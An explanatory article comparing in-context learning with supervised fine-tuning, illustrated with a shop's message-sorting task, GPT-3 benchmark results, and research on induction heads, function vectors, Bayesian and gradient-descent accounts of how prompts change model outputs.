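# In-context learning compared with conventional supervised training

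## What are in-context learning and supervised training?

In-context learning improves a language model's performance on a task by putting worked examples, or other information about the task, in its prompt, without changing the model's internal numbers. In supervised training, which is older and more general, an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. The trained model no longer needs the examples, whereas with in-context learning the prompt must include them every time the model does the task.

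Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods for small data sets, uses the standard definition of machine learning, under which a program learns if its performance on a task, by some measure, improves with experience. This definition does not require the improvement to last. Eight examples in a prompt count as experience, so if they raise accuracy, the program has learned in this sense.

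The two methods can be compared on one small task: sorting a shop's customer messages into billing, delivery and returns.

### Training on 5,000 labelled messages

The shop's staff first label each of 5,000 old messages with the right category. They label a few hundred more and set these aside for a test, because a score on the training messages would not measure generalisation. Generalisation, which is the aim, means good performance on messages the system was not trained on.

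The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Software splits each message into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, converts the tokens into numbers and feeds them to the model. The model outputs three probabilities, one for each category, which add up to one. If training starts from scratch, the weights are initially random, so the first answers are guesses.

A loss function measures how bad an answer is with a single number. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category. Suppose a model gives a message about a lost parcel probabilities of 0.6 for billing, 0.3 for delivery and 0.1 for returns. If delivery is correct, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. If the model had given delivery 0.9, the loss would have been about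 0.1, but at 0.01 it would have been about 4.6.

Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For every weight, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With one step per batch of 50 messages, a single pass through the 5,000 takes 100 steps, and training normally makes several passes. At the end, the staff have a new set of weights and a program that sorts messages without using the 5,000 again.

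Few people would now start from random weights for a job like this, since 5,000 messages are not much text for learning that "parcel" and "package" mean nearly the same thing. They would usually start with a model that has already been pretrained. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe pretraining as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer for each prediction is the token that comes next. The loss and gradient descent work as they do for the shop's messages, but on a far larger scale. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

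If the staff take such a model and continue gradient descent on their 5,000 messages, they are fine-tuning it. This is still supervised training, but from a better starting point. It also still needs labels, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

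### The same task with eight demonstrations

For in-context learning the staff label only eight messages, and write them into a prompt:

```
Sort each message into billing, delivery or returns.
You charged my card twice in March. → billing
The tracking page has not changed for six days. → delivery
How do I send back a lamp that arrived cracked? → returns
(five more messages with their categories)
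My refund went to a card I cancelled. →
```

Each message with its category is a demonstration. The last line contains the new message and stops where its category should come. A pretrained language model takes the whole text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, as it learned to do in pretraining. The shop's program then picks the most probable of the three category names. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with a sentence about liking Jackie Chan. The program compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, and the more probable one is the classification.

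Longer category names tend to get lower total probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per token. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways to score the candidates. A program can fill in each category in turn and compute the probability of the entire text, including the demonstrations. It can also put the category first and compute the probability of the customer's message coming after it.

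As Jurafsky and Martin put it, this process changes the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. The weights stay the same. When the next customer writes, the program sends the instruction and the eight demonstrations again with the new message at the end. If the shop adds a fourth category, someone edits the prompt, whereas the fine-tuned model would need new labels and another round of training.

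A prompt's length is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens. Brown and colleagues put a token at about 0.7 words on average, so a thirty-word message with its label takes about 50 tokens. Eight demonstrations would take 400 tokens, and GPT-3 would have had room for about forty demonstrations. All 5,000 messages would take about 250,000 tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a capacity of up to a million tokens for its Claude models, so a developer today could put the shop's entire training set into the prompt. Using hundreds or thousands of demonstrations is called many-shot prompting. It still counts as in-context learning, which became known for using few examples but isn't defined by their number.

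### The contrast in symbols

Write θ for the weights, f for the model, xᵢ for the i-th message, yᵢ for its correct category and ℓ for the loss on one message. Supervised training looks for new weights θ′ that make the summed loss as small as possible ("argmin" means the value that gives the minimum):

θ′ = argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ),  with i running from 1 to 5,000

Gradient descent is the usual way to approach that minimum. Each step replaces θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the summed loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. After the search, the program sorts a new message x by computing f(x; θ′), so the examples affect the result only through θ′.

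For in-context learning, Dong and colleagues bundle an optional instruction I and the k demonstrations into a context C. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and Y for the set of three categories, the predicted category ŷ is

ŷ = argmax over y in Y of P( y | C, x; θ₀ ),  with C = (I, x₁, y₁, …, x₈, y₈)

This formula involves a search over three categories, not over weights. θ₀ does not change during the task, and the model uses the same θ₀ for every other task. The demonstrations appear to the right of the bar, where they condition the probability, so they affect the answer only while they are in the prompt. When k = 0, the context contains only the instruction, which is zero-shot prompting. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this case involves no "learning" in the traditional sense.

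A developer can also do both by fine-tuning a model and then giving it demonstrations in a prompt. Some researchers fine-tune a model specifically to make it better at using demonstrations, a stage that Dong and colleagues call warmup. One version, symbol tuning, replaces meaningful labels such as "positive" with arbitrary ones such as "foo", so that the model has to infer the rule from the examples.

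Comparing 8 examples in a prompt with 5,000 in a fine-tuning run leaves out pretraining. Both methods start from θ₀, which came from gradient descent on hundreds of billions of tokens. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 came closer to people in how few examples it needed at the time of use, but that its pretraining used far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. In-context learning has high sample efficiency, meaning it needs few examples to reach a given level of performance, but the model has already done most of its learning during pretraining.

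### Two senses of "few-shot learning"

The phrase "few-shot learning" had a different meaning before it was applied to language models. In the older sense, it is mainly a branch of supervised learning for cases where labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a new molecule comes with few clinical records. Ordinary training is unreliable in such cases. Many settings of a large model's weights would give almost no loss on eight messages but make different predictions for the ninth, so having the smallest loss is a poor reason to trust any of them. Wang and colleagues regard this unreliability as the core issue of the field, and the solution is to add prior knowledge from another source.

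Such knowledge can come from practice on many small tasks. In the standard test, N-way K-shot classification, a system receives K labelled examples of each of N classes it has never trained on, and must then sort further cases into those classes. The shop's three categories with two messages each would make a 3-way 2-shot task. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, trained a network on tasks of the same form as the test. In each training "episode" they drew a few classes at random, gave the network a handful of labelled examples (the support set) and some unlabelled cases, and adjusted the weights to reduce its errors on those cases. To label a new case, the trained network compares it with every item in the support set and averages their labels, giving more weight to similar items.

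The network was trained on 1,200 characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and tested on the rest. Given one drawing of each of five new characters, it classified further drawings with 98.1% accuracy. With twenty new characters, it reached 93.8%. Photographs were much harder to classify. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with five classes and one picture of each, the best variant reached 46.6%, where random guessing would get 20%.

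*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) keeps gradient descent but learns a better starting point for it. The method has two nested steps. The inner step uses the few examples from a task i to compute adapted weights θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), which is a single ordinary step of gradient descent. The outer step measures how well the adapted weights do on new examples from the same task, adds this up over many tasks, and adjusts the starting weights θ to improve the total. After enough repetitions, one or two gradient steps on a new task improve performance substantially. The paper describes the result as a model that is easy to fine-tune.

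In the newer sense, few-shot learning means putting demonstrations in a prompt. Dong and colleagues distinguish few-shot learning, which adapts the weights, from in-context learning, which does not. That distinction fits the method of Finn and colleagues but not that of Vinyals and colleagues, whose network labels new classes without changing its weights. A more reliable difference is that researchers trained the older systems on small tasks designed to match the test, while GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text, with no purpose-built few-shot tasks. Brown and colleagues stress the similarity between the two approaches. They describe pretraining as an outer loop, which changes the weights as the model encounters a broad range of tasks hidden in ordinary text, and reading a prompt as an inner loop, which adapts to one task without changing the weights.

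The counting also differs. In the older work, K is the number of examples per class, whereas an "eight-shot" prompt normally contains eight demonstrations in total.

### The GPT-3 comparison

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, could already attempt tasks from the text of a prompt alone, but it did so badly. Brown and colleagues cite its score of 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. They made the approach systematic in their own paper, which began the practice of comparing prompted models with trained ones. They objected that fine-tuning needs new labelled data for every task, and that for many useful tasks this data is hard to collect. They also argued that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples may pick up accidental regularities in them, so that its benchmark score exaggerates its ability. Finally, they pointed out that people can do most language tasks after a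 short instruction or a couple of examples.

Brown and colleagues tested three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the model got an instruction and no demonstrations. In the one-shot setting it got one demonstration, and in the few-shot setting it got as many as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. The demonstrations were drawn at random, usually from the benchmark's training set. To measure the effect of size, the researchers trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, all with the same context window and 300 billion tokens of pretraining. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest.

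Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. The scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, illustrate this pattern. They are averages on development data, and the few-shot column uses 32 demonstrations per task.

| Weights in the model | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
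| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 8.8 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 11.3 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

The gain from demonstrations grows from about 10 points at the smallest model size to 15 at the largest, though not smoothly, and some of it is probably an artefact. On one of the eight tasks, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, every model scored exactly zero without demonstrations. Random guessing would get about half of these right, so the zeros seem to come from a problem with the form of the answers. WiC accounts for about 6 points of the gain at the smallest size and 7 at the largest. The rest of the gain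 still grows, from about 3 points to 8.

The effect of size was clearer on other tasks. One puzzle required the model to recover a word from a string with stray characters between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The largest model solved 8% of these with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 1% to 27%, and the smallest solved almost none with any prompt. Brown and colleagues thought a model was most likely to be learning something new from its prompt on invented puzzles like this, but did not determine how often it only recognises a task from pretraining.

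Demonstrations could also reduce accuracy. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, few-shot prompts written as fill-in-the-blank sentences raised the largest model's accuracy from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's from 43% to 22%. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, demonstrations made almost no difference even for the largest model, which scored 51.4% without them and 51.5% with them.

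GPT-3 scored 71.8 on the SuperGLUE test set with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, a well-known earlier model, scored 69.0 after supervised fine-tuning on about 125,000 labelled examples, and the best fine-tuned system of the day scored 89.0. On development data, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to overtake BERT-Large. Its results varied widely by task. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0, compared with a record of 94.8. On WiC it scored 49.4, no better than chance, while BERT-Large scored 69.6. Current models score far higher than GPT-3 did.

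Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so they had to compare it with models that other people had trained. One of these, BERT-Large, has only about 300 million weights, less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's number. GPT-3's narrow lead over BERT-Large, 71.8 to 69.0, therefore mixes a difference in method with an enormous difference in size. Separating the two would require testing the same model with prompting and with fine-tuning, which the paper left to future work.

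## How can a model learn from a prompt when its weights do not change?

A model's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so eight labelled messages in a prompt can change the answer while the weights stay the same. For the messages to improve the answer, the weights must already contain some general procedure for using demonstrations, which arose during pretraining without anyone designing it. Researchers have described this procedure as a copying circuit, as Bayesian inference and as a hidden form of gradient descent.

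### Attention and induction heads

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents every token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token up to that point. The product is large if the two vectors point in similar directions. The head then averages the values, giving a larger share to tokens whose keys matched better. If q is the query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of the i-th token, the output (leaving out a scaling constant) is

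Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ,  with aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

A formula called softmax makes the shares aᵢ positive and scales them to add up to one. Pretraining fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the prompt, so the same weights can route information differently for different prompts. Most transformers also have a small feed-forward network in each layer, which processes each token's vector separately.

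An induction head uses this routing to continue a pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, illustrates it with the sequence A B C A B. The sensible guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the first time. Two heads in different layers produce this guess together:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that neighbour. The vector at C now also records that B came before it.
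2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the second B. This query matches the keys of tokens that came after a B, so the head attends to C.
3. The induction head copies the identity of C into the vector at the second B, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

The procedure works for any A, B and C, including sequences that never occurred in pretraining. It needs two layers because, without the previous-token head, the key at C would contain no information about B.

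In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared small models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the models were better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Some induction heads respond to approximate matches as well as exact repeats. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found one that could handle lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to a different category.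 When a model sorts customer messages, a head like this could link a new message about a refund to the label of an earlier one about a card charge. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such flexibility. When the matching is approximate, the circuit does something similar to smoothing, which older language models used to give sensible probabilities to word sequences they had never encountered.

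### How much do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never developed these heads and hardly improved with context.

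Two sudden changes can coincide because something else causes both, so the researchers also ran experiments that intervened on the models. They changed the architecture to mix each token's key with the previous token's key, which lets even a single layer do induction. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such removal experiments for their large models, and they conceded that the same transition might produce other circuits that combine heads across layers.

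Later removal experiments have had mixed results. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on synthetic token sequences when the researchers silenced all induction heads. A 3-billion-weight model kept a little of its ability, and silencing the same number of other heads did almost no harm. However, these sequences require exactly the kind of pattern completion that induction heads perform. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested ordinary few-shot tasks in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and reached a different conclusion.

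The study focused mainly on a second type of head, which produces a function vector, also called a task vector. To find these heads, the researchers first recorded each head's average output over many correct prompts for one task, such as giving the antonym of a word. They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head evidently carried information about which task to do. Adding the average outputs of the 2% of heads that raised this probability most gives a vector for the task. In most of the models, inserting this vector while the model processed a shuffled prompt restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

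Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Earlier experiments had made induction heads seem responsible partly because some heads do both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy by about as little as removing heads at random. However, in models above 345 million weights, induction heads affected the difference in loss between early and late tokens more than function-vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues had therefore explained this difference in loss, but not the few-shot accuracy that Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3.

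Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may still help models acquire the more abstract mechanism. In the Pythia models, whose training snapshots are public, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while no head changed in the opposite direction. However, Yin and Steinhardt did not test their idea by preventing induction heads from forming.

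### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The Bayesian account describes what the model computes, but not which circuits compute it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and style. To predict the next token well, a model must infer what sort of document the text comes from. Demonstrations in a prompt can trigger the same inference.

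One of their examples is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and stops after "Marie Curie was". The model should answer "Polish", but "physicist" would also be true. Writing t for a possible task, such as giving a nationality or an occupation, the prediction is

p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(answer | t, prompt) · p(t | prompt)

The prediction is an average of the answers that each task would give, weighted by the probability of each task t given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability, p(t | prompt), is proportional to p(prompt | t) · p(t), which is how well the task fits the prompt multiplied by how common the task was beforehand.

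Suppose that occupation texts are nine times as common as nationality texts, and that each demonstration is ten times as probable under the nationality task as under the occupation task. With no demonstrations, the nationality task has a probability of 10%. One demonstration changes the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, which raises the probability to 53%. A second raises it to 92%, and a third to 99%. The prediction then depends almost entirely on the nationality task, though the model has only selected this task from those it already knew.

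Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial text in which each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits tokens from them. The document's "concept" sets the probabilities of the moves. A few-shot prompt is an unusual document because it contains unlikely transitions, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which would be rare in a biography. Prediction still becomes optimal as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that each one supplies more information about the task than the unnatural joins obscure. Longer demonstrations also help because the inputs contain clues to the task.

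They also trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind. The networks learned in context, but only when the documents had hidden concepts. Even LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, learned this way, so induction heads cannot be the only mechanism. As in real models, the order of demonstrations mattered, and in some settings zero-shot prompts beat few-shot ones. Larger networks learned better from context even when their pretraining loss was no lower, which the theory did not cover.

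The proof assumes that the prompt's task is among the concepts in pretraining, so *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) treats this account as an explanation of "skill recognition". Later researchers have relaxed other assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reviews some work arguing that attention itself can carry out Bayesian averaging, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) formulates a Bayesian model for practical, large-scale language models.

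### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

A model's forward pass is the computation that turns a prompt into an output. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can perform the equivalent of a gradient step during this pass.

Suppose the task is to find a number w such that wx = y for the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4). Conventional training might start at w = 0 and use the loss L = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)². The gradient is Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which at w = 0 equals −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0 + 0.2×10 = 2. For a new input x = 3, the prediction is 2×3 = 6.

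Now give the same numbers to a layer of linear attention, which uses the dot products directly and omits the softmax. Let each xᵢ be a key, each yᵢ a value and the new x the query. The query 3 has products of 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6 with the two keys. The layer multiplies the values by these products, adds the results and scales the total by 0.2:

0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The agreement holds for any numbers, because both methods compute the same sum with the brackets in different places. With α as the step size,

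(α Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) · x = α Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

On the left, gradient descent computes a weight w from the demonstrations and then applies it to x. On the right, attention compares x with each demonstration and adds up the labels, without storing w. The layer's weights only have to supply the step size of 0.2 and separate the inputs from the labels. That step size happens to give the exact answer here. With a step size of 0.1, one step would give w = 1 and a prediction of 3, and a second attention layer could take the next step, to w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5.

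Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten demonstrations. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. The layer also had the same loss as gradient descent on inputs outside the training range, where both did worse. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs to speed up learning. The match was less close with softmax attention. The researchers call these networks "mesa-optimizers", a term from AI safety research for trained models that themselves run an optimisation.

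The experiments also connect this account to induction heads. In most prompts an input and its label are separate tokens, but the construction requires them to be in one vector. When the researchers trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, its first layer learned to combine neighbouring tokens into one vector, much as a previous-token head does, and its second layer performed a step of gradient descent.

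### Does this describe large language models?

Von Oswald and colleagues studied small transformers on simple regression problems, so they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) presents the same kind of construction but warns against taking it as an explanation of how real models behave.

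*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) makes the fullest case against the stronger claim that prompting a real language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. The regression models were trained on sequences of demonstrations in the same format as the test, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. The hand-built construction also requires some matrices whose entries are more than 99.99% zeros. The matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, have far fewer entries near zero.

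Their third argument is that prompting is more sensitive to the order of the demonstrations than gradient descent is. Swapping the two demonstrations in the worked case above leaves the sum unchanged, and order likewise has no effect on any gradient step that uses all the examples at once. Yet LLaMA-7B's answers varied considerably when Shen and colleagues put the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one after another do depend on order, but much less than prompting did in the tests. Prompting and fine-tuning on the same demonstrations also produced different rankings of the most probable next tokens.

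These results are strong evidence against a general equivalence, but weaker evidence against the narrower idea that a small learning process runs somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over the demonstrations, which is very different from taking one or two steps on an internal linear model. They also tried updating only one matrix in one layer, but searching every possible part of the network was computationally infeasible. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

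One reply drops the restriction to linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of the feed-forward network that follows attention. Let a be the attention output without the demonstrations, δ the difference they make and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. In the simplest case,

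W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a,  with ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With ordinary numbers, if W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1, the left side is 3×3 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 1.5, so the right side is 4.5×2 = 9 as well. The computer never calculates ΔW, but the output is the same as if it had changed the weights and removed the demonstrations from the prompt.

This identity holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights, so it does not by itself show that anything useful happens. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can write any sequence of additive weight changes as gradient descent on some loss. As evidence that the implied changes amount to learning, they compared them with fine-tuning updates and found that both pointed in similar directions and reduced test error at similar rates. But this comparison again used a transformer trained on linear regression. The reply removes a mathematical restriction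 but leaves largely unanswered the main objection, which concerns language models trained on ordinary text.

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are compatible. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a proposal that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference through gradient descent, and that larger ones come closer because they can take more steps. Regression makes this plausible because repeated gradient steps approach the least-squares solution, which matches the Bayesian prediction when the data are noise-free and determine the answer.

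### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it has already learned. Changing the labels in the demonstrations helps to show which is happening. If the shop assigned its eight messages to billing, delivery and returns by rolling a die, the prompt would still show that the job is to sort customer messages into these categories. A model that only needs to recognise the task should therefore do nearly as well as before, while one that learns from the demonstrations which messages belong in which category should do badly.

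In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-3, and found that replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Recognizing the task was evidently enough for much of what those models did. The finding doesn't extend to every task. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, where the answers might be antonyms, shuffling the answers removed most of the evidence of what the task was.

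Flipped labels are a harder test because the demonstrations consistently contradict what the model learned in pretraining. In a prompt about film reviews, for example, every favourable review is labelled "negative". When Jerry Wei and colleagues tried this in 2023, small language models largely kept giving the usual answers, but large ones could follow the flipped labels. To do so, a model has to use the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt, because recognising the familiar task would lead it to the usual answer. This is still simpler than learning a new distinction, since the model only has to reverse one it already knows.

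Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used a mapping that pretraining would give a model almost no help with. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100. A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated two classes, which had the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud". Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, learned to distinguish the classes using demonstrations in the prompt. With up to 200 demonstrations per class, it classified new pairs about as accurately as the same model did after fine-tuning on the same examples.

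The model showed biases that a neutral statistical procedure would not. It favoured boundaries near the diagonal, particularly with few demonstrations, as if the task were to say which of the two numbers was larger. It also tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with a demonstration. When the demonstrations strictly alternated between the classes, it gave every new pair the label that was next in turn, whatever the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that the model can select among several procedures, depending on the prompt.

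The two methods produced different internal activations at the same accuracy. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers had collapsed into two opposite clusters, one for each label. With demonstrations in the prompt, the activations kept much more information about the individual inputs. This is further evidence that prompting a language model is not equivalent to fine-tuning it, and it may help explain why the two methods can generalise differently.

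### Which training data produce in-context learning, and when does it fade?

A network acquires in-context learning only if using the context reduces its training loss. Experiments by Xie and colleagues suggest that coherent documents meet this condition, because their earlier sentences help predict the later ones. Shen and colleagues mention another candidate, burstiness, which a team led by Stephanie Chan proposed in 2022. Data are bursty if an item that is rare overall tends to recur once it has appeared, as a surname does in a novel. A circuit that copies from the context helps predict any recurring name, so it reduces the loss more than memorising rare names one by one.

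In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. They could describe its formation with three quantities, although the network has many more weights.

The variety of tasks in training also matters. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on mixtures of different numbers of tasks. In one setting, each task was an urn with a fixed proportion of each type of ball, and the network had to predict the next draw. They compared the network with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the balls come from one of the training urns. The generalising predictor assumes any proportions are possible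 and estimates them from the draws so far.

Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. After a single red ball, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 82%, which is correct if the ball came from one of these urns. The generalising predictor, which adds one imaginary ball of each colour to its counts, gives 2/3. But if the balls come from a new urn and 60 of the first 100 are red, the memorising predictor puts almost all its probability on the 90% urn and gives red a probability of 90%. The generalising predictor gives 61/102, or about 60%.

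With few tasks in the mixture, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks behaved like the memorising predictor. With many, they behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers they first generalised and later switched to memorising, so their ability to handle new tasks faded with further training. Earlier researchers had observed this fading and named it transience. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

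log odds of memorising over generalising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each needs. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, and early in training this extra complexity outweighs its lower loss, so the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss accumulates and eventually outweighs the complexity, and the network switches to memorising. More tasks delay the switch because the memorising predictor has more urns to store and a smaller advantage in loss. If the two predictors become similar enough, the delay could in theory grow without limit.

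With only the three constants α, β and γ fitted, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs. In regression it accounted for 97% of the variance on average, and it did similarly well for urns and classification. Wider feed-forward networks memorised more readily, which corresponds to a smaller penalty for complexity in the fitted formula. The analysis covers small networks in settings where two strategies explain nearly all of their behaviour, and language models may not follow the same course. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, few-shot accuracy kept rising gradually throughout training.

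The work also settles part of an older dispute over whether networks that generalise are Bayesian. Some researchers had said they are not, because memorising the training tasks gives the best predictions on them. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a Bayesian learner will also begin by generalising if it assumes from the start that simpler predictors are more probable.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies circuits behind such strategies in small networks. One is a generalised induction head, which collects statistics from the context. Another, called a task recognition head, pools the context into a task vector and decodes a prediction from it. The paper shows that a task vector can also support perfect generalisation to new tasks if the network is large enough and its training data are diverse enough, so the second circuit cannot be equated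 with recognition alone.

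## How many examples does each method need, and which is more accurate?

With the same pretrained model and the same labelled examples, prompting tends to be more accurate when there are only a few examples, and fine-tuning when there are hundreds. Fine-tuning often becomes more accurate at a few dozen examples, but the number varies widely. On some tasks, fine-tuning matched or beat prompting with sixteen examples, while in one mathematics test, prompting with three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000.

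### What a fair comparison holds equal

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a far smaller fine-tuned model. Liu, Tam and colleagues made a comparison more favourable to the smaller model in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). They took T0, which has 11 billion weights, and trained only a small set of added numbers that rescale its keys, values and feed-forward activations. With 20 to 70 training examples per task, as many as Brown and colleagues had used, T0 scored 72.4% across nine data sets. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and the examples in its prompt, scored 66.6%. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, the tuned model scored 75.8%, GPT-3 62.7% and people 73.5%.

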